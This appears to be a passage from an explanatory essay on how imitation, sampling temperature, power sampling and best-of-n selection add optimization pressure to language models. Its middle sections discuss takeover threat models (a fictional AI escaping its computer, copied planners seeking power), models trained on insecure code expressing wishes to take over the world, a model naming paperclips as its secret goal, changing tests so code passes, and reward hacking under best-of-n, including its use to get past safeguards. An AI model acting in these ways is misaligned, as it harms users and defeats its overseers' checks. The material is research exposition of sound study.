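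Stories work the same way. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. In the completion, David writes a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to keep track of what each of them wanted and what Linda didn't know.

When a language model writes as a character with goals, the goals belong to the character rather than the model. An Astral Codex Ten essay on language models as "simulators" gives the example of predicting what an old manuscript says. A person with that job might phone a librarian at Oxford. A language model might be able to explain how to make the call, but it just computes probabilities for the next word.

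Copied optimization is enough to bring back tail-seeking pressure. In the example of the 1,000 plans, the demonstrator chose evenly among them. If the demonstrator had instead compared all the proxy scores and taken the highest, a faithful imitator would pick the harmful plan every time, even though it was never trained on reward and its amplification relative to the base model was exactly 1.

### Prediction can be harder than writing

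Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that a model trained only to imitate is not limited to the ability of the best writers in its data. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list whose entries give the product of two primes, followed by the two primes. Anyone can write such an entry by multiplying two primes. But the product comes first, so a model has to factor it to predict the rest, which is far harder.

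Less contrived text has the same property. Scientists observe the results of an experiment before writing them down, but a model has to predict those results from the description of the method. Predicting which mistake a particular person will make also takes more knowledge than making it. So log loss keeps rewarding improvement after a model has reached the level of the people it learns from.

A model that predicts text better than people can still be worse than them at other tasks. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) cites an experiment on a podcast transcript in which the combined guesses of 50 people got the next word right 28 per cent of the time. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, got it right 36 per cent of the time, though it wrote much worse than most adults.

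Most of the objections in readers' replies accept that human ability sets no upper limit on the training task. One reader objected that Yudkowsky's title makes a claim about what GPTs are, while his argument only supports a claim about their task. Another pointed out that a loss function shows what would score well but very little about what a limited system will learn. A model with finite capacity would waste it by trying to foresee someone's random slips, and the easiest way to predict systematic errors is often to copy the process that makes them. A third compared the task to rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a player can win a third of the time without any special skill.

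Yudkowsky answered that the post was aimed at people who think a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the writers, and it succeeds against that view. Christiano's reply to the post raised a question that is more useful for this subject. He asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say, or *via* predicting it. Someone could ask a model how a news story will turn out, or ask it to predict a person reasoning through that question step by step. If the second answer is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. A copied method should bring human habits with it, including the habit of stopping at a reasonable point, but an ability the model developed in order to predict need not.

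### Could a copied goal outgrow the person?

Three of the arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer start with a model copying the planning of the people or agents it predicts. The first, Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), argues that a flexible learner that prefers simple explanations and trains on human decisions should recover something like the planning behind them, but probably not the exact process. For instance, a person plans only so far ahead, and the copy might lose that limit because planning without one is simpler to describe. A planner without that limit could have reason to seek power. Krueger was quite unsure how much this mattered and noted that mistakes in imitating a person might be fairly harmless.

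Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should be clever enough to tell human planning from optimal planning. No human has ever planned optimally in the sense that involves seizing the world to be sure of success, so the data contain no examples of it. They think the argument conflates the ordinary human competence found in the data with the unlimited competence in the prediction of disaster.

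A rough calculation suggests that training on human records would favor a model of people as planners with limits over a simpler model without them. Suppose that leaving out the limit makes the planner's description 20 bits shorter. Suppose also that whenever a person stops at the limit, the unlimited planner had given that choice a probability of only one in a hundred, while the limited planner was nearly certain of it. Encoding each such choice then takes about 6.6 more bits with the unlimited planner, so four of them outweigh its advantage. Human records contain an enormous number of examples of people stopping at reasonable points. But they can't correct the omission of a limit that never appears in them, such as what people would decline to do with powers nobody has had.

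The character-destiny argument comes from Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). In the story, an AI in training reads an old web page about Clippy, a fictional AI that turns on its makers to produce paperclips. The page matches the AI's own circumstances, and the AI assigns a probability of 0.001 per cent to being Clippy. Its choices shift slightly towards what Clippy would do. It treats those choices as further evidence that it is Clippy, and the probability climbs until the AI breaks out of its computer.

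Cohen and Hutter doubt this would happen, because a model trained on data from people has little reason to infer that a superintelligence is writing unless someone deliberately sets up such a story. They also argue that even then the model wouldn't take over the world, because it would be predicting a human author, and human authors don't know how to do that. A novelist, for example, couldn't conquer the world by typing a villain's actions on a keyboard connected to the internet.

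This seems right about conquest, but it is less reassuring about things authors know how to do, such as ordinary hacking. The AI in the story was also trained on reward, so it isn't a pure predictor. The reward for being Clippy is so large that even a tiny chance of being Clippy steers the AI's behaviour, whereas a pure predictor with the same belief would act like Clippy about once in 100,000 tries. But the feedback doesn't require reward. As in a repetition loop, it only requires a model that treats its own earlier output as evidence of what comes next.

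Yudkowsky made the rational-subroutine argument in a 2023 tweet. If a system can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means, then some part of it can reason that way, and that part may find that controlling people best serves its ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that the part would have learned the human version of such reasoning, which is good but a bit lazy. They also distinguish computing a plan from acting on it. If the part works out which emails and bank transfers would get some computers manufactured, the plan has no effect unless something sends those emails and makes those transfers. Inside the predictor, the plan is only a set of values in memory that helps predict what a person would type next.

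Even if a model only writes text, other people can act on what it writes. The Astral Codex Ten essay imagines a user who asks for the best way to obtain paperclips and is told to run a certain piece of code. The harm depends on whether the user is foolish enough to run it. Developers also now routinely connect models to software that carries out what the models write.

### Copying a learner

These arguments are about what training should favour, but some experiments directly test whether a model trained only to predict can end up pursuing a goal.

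Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded the entire training of many reinforcement-learning agents, each on its own task, from early failures to competence. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each action from the long history of observations, actions and rewards before it. The only training signal was log loss. They then froze the transformer's weights and let it act in new tasks, with the record of its own attempts as the history.

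In one task, an agent on a dark 9-by-9 grid has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There are 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions, and the training histories covered fewer than 2,000 of them. The network explored, found the key and door, and over repeated attempts came close to the best possible score, mostly on combinations absent from its training data. Its weights stayed frozen throughout, whereas the original agents had improved by updating theirs.

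Laskin and colleagues also trained a network of the same kind on expert play alone, without the learning that led up to it. In most settings this network failed to explore or improve. When they gave both networks a record of mediocre play to start from, the expert-trained network stayed at about that level, while the other improved until it was nearly optimal. To learn a near-optimal strategy, the network needed a context (the stretch of history it can use at once) that covered two to four attempts, because improvement is only visible across attempts.

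A test with slot machines shows that the network had copied a method. Each task had ten machines and 100 pulls. The machines likely to give rewards were odd-numbered 95 per cent of the time during training, but mostly even-numbered in the test. The network still did nearly as well as the algorithm it had learned from, so it can't just have memorized where the rewards were.

A network that has learned to pursue whatever is rewarded would presumably pursue a faulty reward too, even though none of its training tasks had one. Given the 1,000 plans, it might start by choosing almost at random, see the scores, and settle on the harmful plan that was mistakenly scored 12.

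The copy needed fewer attempts to learn than the algorithms it copied, partly because those algorithms ran many agents in parallel, while the copy learned from one agent's history at a time. Laskin and colleagues could also make the copy learn faster by keeping only every tenth attempt from each history, so that the agent improved more from one recorded attempt to the next. The original algorithms still reached slightly higher final scores.

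Later work has found the ability to learn from context somewhat fragile. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that the method needs histories from thousands of training runs and that the ability can fade as training goes on. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) extends the method to continuous actions and warns that learning becomes unstable if the histories are too sparse. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) calls the choice of histories the critical design variable. For example, if tasks or rewards change partway through the histories, the model may also learn to adapt to such changes.

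### Copying a search

Ordinary text rarely records learning this completely, because people publish the proof and leave out the failed attempts. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the training text includes them.

They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example in their format, with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. The search first multiplies 2 by 5 to get 10, but the 3 is still unused, and adding or subtracting it gives 13 or 7. It goes back and multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, but adding or subtracting 5 gives 11 or 1. It goes back again, adds 2 and 3 to get 5, and adds the original 5 to reach 10. The record includes all these steps, in order, as text.

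Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 such records by running 12 simple search programs on problems with four starting numbers. About 57 per cent of the records reached the target. They trained one language model on these messy records and another on optimal solutions to the same 500,000 problems. On new problems, the first model was right 51 per cent of the time and the second 26 per cent, even though the second had seen far more correct solutions.

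The search model made illegal moves in less than 1 per cent of its steps and didn't closely follow any one of the 12 programs. Its accuracy was slightly below their average, respectable given that it had to do the arithmetic itself. It overtook them only after Gandhi and colleagues trained it further to produce correct answers. It then solved 36 per cent of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the 12 programs could solve.

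The imitator could already produce better searches but was unlikely to. In *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), researchers gave such a model the first steps of an optimal solution and had it finish the search. The more steps they supplied, the more often the model succeeded, and the less probable the resulting search record was under the model.

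### Flaws that come with the copy

An imitator copies its demonstrators' bad methods along with the good ones. Some programmers make a failing test pass by changing the test, and a faithful imitator will do so about as often as they do, and more often when the earlier code suggests a careless author. A model that learned from agents exploiting a bug in their reward would learn to exploit such bugs. In both cases the demonstrators have already optimized against a faulty measure, and training on log loss teaches the model to reproduce the resulting behavior.

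People's choices about what to publish also distort the text that models learn from. Suppose 100 people put their savings into a risky scheme and 10 of them get rich. All 10 write about it, but only 9 of the 90 who lost money do. In the resulting text the scheme works 10 times out of 19, or 53 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent. A model that predicts this text perfectly will reproduce the 53 per cent. If someone uses it for advice, it will recommend long shots because successes are overrepresented in the text. This pressure towards extreme results comes from authors and editors, before training begins.

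The Countdown model that saw only clean solutions had the same trouble as the racing kart, with no examples of recovery to copy.

### Which character a model plays

A base model can continue the writing of an honest person or a swindler, so the optimization it reproduces depends on which kind of author it infers. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that this remains largely true after a model is trained into an assistant. On their account, that training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, and each training example is evidence about what that character is like.

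Suppose the model starts out 99 per cent confident that the Assistant is well-meaning and 1 per cent that it is malicious. A well-meaning assistant slips a security hole into someone's code once in 1,000 times, and a malicious one does it half the time. After one example of such code, the probability of malice is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but it can have a similar effect. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code on simple tasks began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. The broader change doesn't occur if the user explicitly asks for insecure code in the training examples. That fits the calculation, because a well-meaning assistant would also write such code on request.

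Researchers looking for these characters inside GPT-4o found a pattern of activity that grew stronger after this kind of training and also appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. The model misbehaved more when they artificially strengthened the pattern and less when they weakened it.

Models can also copy characters from fiction about AI. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal and left the model to fill in the goal. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips. They consider it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged this, whereas the idea is common in stories about AI. This is a mild case of character destiny, in which the researchers deliberately set up the story.

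Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from the character the model plays. They attribute some odd behaviour, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 insisting that 3 + 5 = 8 is incorrect and then that it is correct, to a model trying and failing to play a character. They may be right, but an account that can explain any strange behaviour this way is hard to refute.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. Where they added documents, these made up about 1 per cent of the data. They then asked each model to choose between a well-behaved and a misbehaving action in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to build a successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The table gives the share of misbehaving choices. The first set of scenarios matched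 the situations in the added documents, and the second came from textbooks that the researchers had excluded from those documents.

| Text about AI in the training data | Matched scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

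A coin toss between two options would give 50 per cent, so the model trained on ordinary web text was closer to choosing at random than to always choosing badly. Adding bad examples hardly changed this, and changed nothing in the textbook scenarios. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, which lasted through later training. After identical further training, and with a prompt meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model with ordinary text. The model with bad examples also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one, possibly because later training can more easily correct behaviour that a model already represents clearly. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and their answers may not predict what a large model would do when using tools.

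### Does the copied pressure stop where the demonstrator did?

With imitation alone, both the Countdown model and the distilled learners performed slightly below their demonstrators. This is evidence that prediction doesn't by itself push a copied optimizer much further than the original went.

But a model that imitates a searcher or a learner copies a procedure, and that procedure can optimize more strongly when it runs for longer. Suppose a person draws 10 of the 1,000 plans at random and takes the one with the highest proxy score. That person picks the harmful plan 1 per cent of the time, and so does a faithful imitator. If the imitator draws 500 plans before choosing, it picks the harmful plan half the time, although it compares plans in the same way as the person.

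A faithful copy would also stop after 10, as people in the data do. But people often stop for reasons that don't appear in the text, such as being tired or having a train to catch. As Krueger mentioned, the person may know things that the imitator doesn't, and the right decision may look very different without that knowledge. A model can learn roughly when people stop without learning why. If software then prompts it to keep searching, it has few examples of people who searched that long from which to learn when to stop.

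## Lowering the sampling temperature

Lowering the sampling temperature can also introduce optimization into a predictor's output, even if the predictor isn't copying a searcher. The temperature is a number that controls how randomly each token is drawn, and lowering it makes the model choose its most probable tokens more often. Developers often do this to make answers more reliable. It requires no search, further training or outside score.

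### What temperature does to one choice

If uᵢ is the logit (the raw score) that the model gives to token i, and t is the temperature, the program draws that token with probability

p_t(i) = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

At t = 1, the program samples from the model's own probabilities. Dividing the logits by t is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.25 therefore raises each probability to the fourth power before rescaling. In the limit as t approaches 0, the program always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

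Suppose that in some chess position 40 per cent of players make the same move and 10 per cent make each of six others. The common move is 4 times as likely as any other. At a temperature of 0.25 it becomes 4⁴, or 256, times as likely, and a model that had learned these frequencies would play it 98 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature has this effect whether or not the move is good. The model would play this position much better than the people it learned from if the common move is the best one, but would blunder 98 per cent of the time instead of 40 if the move is a tempting mistake.

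Lowering the temperature makes rare options even less likely. A move with a probability of one in a million would drop to about 4 in 10²³. In this position, every move below about 30 per cent loses probability, and no move can gain by more than a factor of 2.5, which would make the common move certain. The probabilities of the 1,000 equally likely plans don't change, because equal probabilities remain equal when raised to the same power.

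Some of this shrinkage corrects the model's mistakes. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt) argues that training encourages language models to put a little probability on every token, because log loss grows without limit as the probability of the actual next token approaches zero. If this takes up 1 per cent of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens has a 99 per cent chance of containing at least one token drawn from that 1 per cent, and the model must then continue from it. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2020) found that plain sampling from GPT-2 gave incoherent text, and attributed this to the tens of thousands of improbable tokens at the bottom of each distribution. It proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens that together hold, say, 95 per cent of the probability.

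A cut like this also removes words that people really write. Hewitt found that with GPT-2 it could allow only "is" after "My name", although "My name was" is also correct English.

### Why the likeliest text is an odd text

A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time illustrates what happens over many choices. Its most likely run of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is the more likely result of each toss. But that run has a probability of about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so in practice nobody will ever see it. Any particular run with 60 heads and 40 tails is 11 million times less likely than 100 heads, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such runs, and together they make up 8 per cent of results. Nearly all runs have between 45 and 75 heads.

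At a temperature of 0.25, the coin lands heads 83.5 per cent of the time. A typical run has about 84 heads, and the original coin gets at least that many only about once in five million runs. At a temperature of 0.1, all 100 tosses come up heads in about 18 per cent of runs. Each toss is only 1.64 times as likely to land heads as before, but a run of 100 heads is about 3 × 10²¹ times as likely. In the same way, a low temperature favours the likelier options at each step of a text, and over many steps this can produce a text that the model would almost never produce by plain sampling.

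Translation programs in 2019 used models far weaker than today's. They looked for the most probable translation using beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial translations word by word and drops the rest. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced an exact search, much too slow for ordinary use, that always found the most probable output. In a test on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German, the most probable translation was empty for 51.8 per cent of them. The score for similarity to human translations fell from 30.3 with beam search to 2.1 with exact search, so the ordinary programs worked well only because beam search often missed the most probable translation.

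This happens because each extra word multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1. Suppose a model gives each word of a good translation a probability of about 0.7. A 30-word translation then has a probability of about 2 in 100,000. If the model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to stopping before the first word, the empty translation is more than four times as likely as the good one. Plain sampling would return the empty translation once in 10,000 sentences, while exact search would return it every time. Long sentences fared worst, and beyond 40 tokens the highest-scoring translation was almost always empty. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the original, many were only slightly longer than that minimum.

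Holtzman and colleagues saw similar failures in open-ended writing. Given the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 with beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, much like the loops that come from drift. With a wider beam, the model tended to stop immediately. In human writing, the probability that the same model gave each successive word jumped up and down, while the words that beam search chose became more and more predictable.

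The studies that followed, summarised in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024), found that quality rises with a text's probability up to a point and then falls. The turning point lies near the average surprisal of human writing.

### Sharpening whole answers

Temperature changes each token's odds without regard to what is likely to come after it. The power distribution sharpens complete texts instead:

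p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

Here x is a whole text, the sum is over all possible texts, and an exponent α corresponds to a temperature of 1/α. *Power-SMC* (2026) explains that temperature rescales the probabilities at each token, while the power distribution rescales them once, over complete texts.

Lowering the temperature and sampling from the power distribution can favour different first letters, as in this example adapted from Karan and Du, with the numbers changed so that they add up to 1. A tiny model writes two-letter texts. It gives "ab" a probability of 0.45, "ba" and "bb" 0.275 each, and "aa" zero. Plain sampling starts with b 55 per cent of the time. With α = 2, lowering the temperature squares the probabilities of the first letter, which gives 0.45² = 0.2025 for a and 0.55² = 0.3025 for b, so b comes first 60 per cent of the time. The power distribution squares the probabilities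 of whole texts and then adds them up, which gives 0.2025 for texts starting with a and 2 × 0.275² = 0.151 for texts starting with b, so a comes first 57 per cent of the time.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Scalable Power Sampling* that this difference is a single factor for each candidate token, found by raising the probability of each possible continuation to the power α and adding the results. After a, the only continuation has probability 1, so the factor is 1. After b, there are two continuations with probability one half each, so the factor is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, which halves b's weight and puts it behind a. The power distribution thus favours tokens that lead to predictable continuations. At the last token there is nothing left to predict, so the two methods agree.

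Nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate the power distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25, then picks a random position in the text and rewrites everything from there on. It scores the two versions by their probability to the power α, with a correction for how likely the rewriting step is to produce each one. It always keeps the new version if it scores higher, and sometimes keeps it if it scores lower. After ten such attempts it moves on to the next block. The whole procedure generates almost nine times as many tokens as writing the answer once.

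The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small base model, solved with each method, and the percentage solved by a version of it trained with reinforcement learning on math problems.

| Method | Contest mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature (0.25) | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
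| Power sampling (α = 4) | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Lowering the temperature alone gave two thirds of the improvement that reinforcement learning gave on mathematics. Accuracy was best at α = 4 and changed little for α above 2. With an infinite α, the program would keep only rewrites that raise the probability. Karan and Du point out that maximizing probability does not necessarily give the best reasoning.

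*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) explains why sharpening helps. A model may give the correct answer more probability than any single wrong answer and still usually be wrong, because the wrong answers together have more. Sharpening makes the correct answer more likely in such cases, including the chess position if the common move is the right one. The paper also trains sharpening into a model's weights, which raised its accuracy on MATH500 by up to 23 points at an unchanged temperature. Checking the temperature setting would not reveal this kind of sharpening.

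The power distribution itself may not explain the gains from power sampling. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that existing samplers never get close to it. At high α, Karan and Du's sampler accepted almost only rewrites with a higher probability. A much simpler program wrote 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, replaced them with copies of the 4 most probable so far. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0 per cent, compared with 70.6 for the sampler from *Power-SMC* and 63.1 for low temperature.

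Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution directly. The base model collapsed into overly short answers, the same problem as the empty translations seven years earlier. A version already trained to follow instructions did not collapse, presumably because that training had taught it roughly how long an answer should be. It scored 78.4 per cent, the best result of any method on that model.

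### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Sampling at low temperature can make an imitator better than everyone it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (*Transcendence*, 2024) trained small transformers to predict the text of online chess games, character by character, without showing them a board or the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data, but the third did not outperform the players in its data.

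Lowering the temperature helps because it works like a majority vote. Weak players often find a reasonable move, and their blunders differ, so no single blunder gets many votes. Zhang and colleagues prove that without a lower temperature, the model can't play better than the best player it was trained on, at least when all the players face the same positions, because its play is then an average of theirs. In the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the lower temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and much of that came from large gains in a few positions. Zhang and colleagues think the third model gained nothing because stronger players vary less. A player rated 1000 is something like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but 1500 and 2000 players differ in more than random errors.

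They also say that this removes errors but is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. The model plays a move that many of the players in its training data would have played when playing well.

The vote depends on the errors being independent. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), simulated experts wrote about a made-up world. Each expert had a 20 per cent chance of knowing any given fact, and otherwise believed a random falsehood. A model trained on 100 of them got over 80 per cent of the facts right at a temperature of 0, but stayed close to 20 per cent at a temperature of 1. Abreu and colleagues note that real people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, so a vote can't always help. Suppose 20 of 100 experts know a fact, 30 share one false belief and 50 are each wrong in a different way. A model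 that matches them is right 20 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, but never at a temperature of 0, because it always gives the shared false belief. In the same way, if most programmers leave the same security hole in a certain kind of code, a model at a temperature of 0 will leave it every time.

Sharpening can also make a vote pick the wrong answer when it would otherwise have picked the right one. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) studies self-consistency, which draws several complete solutions and takes the most common final answer. Suppose a model can reach the right answer by three different solutions, each with a probability of 10 per cent. It reaches one wrong answer by a single solution at 15 per cent, and 55 other wrong answers at 1 per cent each. The right answer has 30 per cent of the probability, twice its nearest rival's share, so it wins a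 large vote. With α = 4, the right answer rises to 37 per cent, but the leading wrong answer rises to 63 per cent. A single sample is now more likely to be correct, but a large vote is almost sure to be wrong.

Yang and colleagues tested this with three small models on three sets of problems, in programming, mathematics and physics. They drew eight solutions for each problem and weighted them as the power distribution with α = 4 would. The weighted vote did worse than a plain vote in seven of the nine cases. In the worst case, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on contest mathematics, the plain vote was right 34.1 per cent of the time and the weighted vote 15.7 per cent, which is lower than the 21.5 per cent for a single unweighted sample.

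This could happen because a solution whose log-probability is just 2 nats higher than another's gets about 400 times the weight, and the log-probabilities of long solutions can easily differ by more than that. The vote then amounts to picking the most probable of the eight. The effect of the weighting also depends on how widely the solutions' probabilities differ, which varies from problem to problem. Yang and colleagues' fix weights the eight solutions by rank instead of raw probability, and the weight stops increasing near the top of the ranking. It beat the plain vote in five of the nine cases and never trailed it by more than 1 point.

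### Is this a search for extremes?

Lowering the sampling temperature can formally count as tail-seeking pressure. Talwar and colleagues show that the power distribution is exactly what reinforcement learning would produce if the reward were the base model's own log-probability of a text and a KL penalty held the trained model near the base. That reward, like any proxy, has errors at its extremes. The translation case fits the definition because a small error about when to stop, which plain sampling would rarely reveal, determined the output for half of the translations.

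Pushing a text's probability to an extreme is much less alarming than doing the same with most proxies. The most probable texts are short, repetitive or predictable, so favoring them mostly leads to dull failures. A low temperature would make a model less likely to pick a rare harmful act in any one decision, or to carry out an unusual scheme, which would need some unlikely choices. The greater danger is a harmful act that is already common.

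The exception is a rare outcome that people reach by common steps, which a lower temperature can make more likely. Suppose that after each loss, 60 per cent of the gamblers in the training data bet again and 40 per cent go home. Only 0.6 per cent of them bet again ten times in a row. A model that imitates them at a temperature of 0.25 bets again 83.5 per cent of the time, so it makes all ten bets 16 per cent of the time. With greedy decoding, it always bets again. Because very few people in the data went that far, the model has few examples of what to do next.

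Sampling whole records from the power distribution would have the opposite effect in this case, because the most likely complete record, with a probability of 40 per cent, is the one that ends after the first loss. If each bet is always described in the same words, then with α = 4 the gambler goes home at once in 87 per cent of records and bets again ten times in a row in only about one in 750 million.

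## Sampling many answers and keeping the best

Lowering the temperature makes a model's most likely choices even more likely, while best-of-n selects among its answers using an outside score. A program draws n complete answers to the same question from the base model, gives each a proxy score and returns the highest-scoring one. The scorer might be a reward model, a set of software tests or a program that checks proofs. The model's weights stay the same, so anyone who can sample from a model and score its answers can use the method.

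Best-of-n is plain sampling when n = 1, and it approaches a search for the highest score as n grows. For the 1,000 equally likely plans, it returns the harmful one whenever that plan is among the draws, because its mistaken score of 12 is the highest. This happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 9.5 per cent for n = 100 and 63 per cent for n = 1,000.

### How far best-of-n can move a model

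The program can only return an answer that it has drawn. Each draw is x with probability p(x), so x turns up at least once in n draws with a probability of at most n × p(x). Therefore

q(x) ≤ n × p(x)

and the amplification cap of best-of-n is n, for kinds of output as well as for single answers. The argument makes no use of the score, so the cap holds even if an enemy wrote the scorer. It also holds for any other rule that picks one of n draws.

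To see what happens to the rest of the distribution, rank each answer by the fraction u of the base model's answers that score below it. If no two answers tie, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for a single draw. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating this gives the density

n × uⁿ⁻¹

which is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u. With n = 10, the top answer becomes 10 times as likely and an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes about 50 times less likely. Only the top 23 per cent of answers gain at all.

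The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n returns. For those answers the average of log u is −1/n, so

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. When scores can tie, it is an upper bound, a result that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) credits to Beirami and colleagues.

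The cap is weaker when people apply the method repeatedly. Developers sometimes train a model to imitate the winning answers. Aminian and colleagues note that Meta did this with Llama 2. If the trained model copies those answers perfectly, a second round starts from the new probabilities, and two rounds of best-of-100 can make an outcome 10,000 times as likely. Selecting the best candidate at each reasoning step multiplies the caps in the same way. People trying to get around a model's safeguards also use best-of-n, scoring answers by how far the model complied, and a large enough n makes the cap useless against them.

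### The winner's curse

When bidders in an auction have to estimate what something is worth, as with drilling rights, the highest bid tends to come from someone who estimated too high, so the winner often overpays. Economists call this the winner's curse. Best-of-n sampling has the same problem, because an answer can get the top score by being good or by being overrated.

Suppose all the answers are equally good and the scorer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's score then overstates its quality by 1.5 on average with 10 answers and by 3.2 with 1,000, though the winner is no better than the rest. Now suppose that quality also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the winner's apparent advantage is then real. With 1,000 answers, the winner scores about 4.6 above the average answer and is about 2.3 better.

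The winner's curse makes the winning score misleading, but drawing more samples can still improve the answer. More samples do damage only when the highest scores come increasingly from errors, as happens with the 1,000 plans. Suppose the harmless plans have true values spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the harmful plan has a true value of −100. A single draw then has an average true value of 4.9. Best-of-9 averages 8.0, the highest for any n. Best-of-100 averages −0.6 and best-of-1,000 about −60, even though the average proxy score keeps rising with n.

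Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known measurement of this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Asking people to judge enough answers would be very expensive, so they used a fixed reward model in place of human judges and trained the proxies on its preference labels. They could then measure how true quality, as defined by the fixed model, changed with KL divergence for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

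### Does quality always fall in the end?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem about best-of-n and a family of similar methods in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They argue that as n grows, average true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once, because raising n always moves probability from lower-ranked answers to higher-ranked ones.

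They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows four patterns:

- quality rises throughout
- quality rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking
- quality falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking
- quality falls from the start

When n is very large, the selected answer almost always comes from the top of the proxy's ranking. Increasing n further raises or lowers quality depending on whether the answers at the very top are better or worse than those just below.

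The theorem as stated covers any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is good if the proxy ranks it between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1 per cent, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 40 per cent of the time for n = 1, 61 per cent for n = 3, 5 per cent for n = 50 and 63 per cent for n = 1,000. This curve turns twice, so it is a counterexample. The theorem does hold if quality itself turns at most once as the proxy's ranking goes up, which seems a reasonable guess for many scorers but is an extra assumption. Without it, quality that is falling at n = 50 may recover at larger n, and quality that is rising may still fall.

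In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues had a small model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They treated a reward model's score as the true quality. Their proxy score matched it except among the best summaries, where they reversed the order so that better summaries got lower scores. As they expected, the true quality of the chosen summary rose and then fell as n, the number of summaries to choose from, increased.

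The second experiment was less artificial. Scores from a reward model trained on human preferences served as the true quality, and the proxies were much smaller models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of its judgements. For some proxies, the researchers made a random quarter of those judgements wrong. As n grew, quality rose and then fell even for some proxies with clean training data, and the effect was stronger with corrupted data and with fewer examples. Some proxies made quality worse from the start. With others, quality stayed flat or fell at first and then suddenly improved at high n.

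### Right answers against wrong ones

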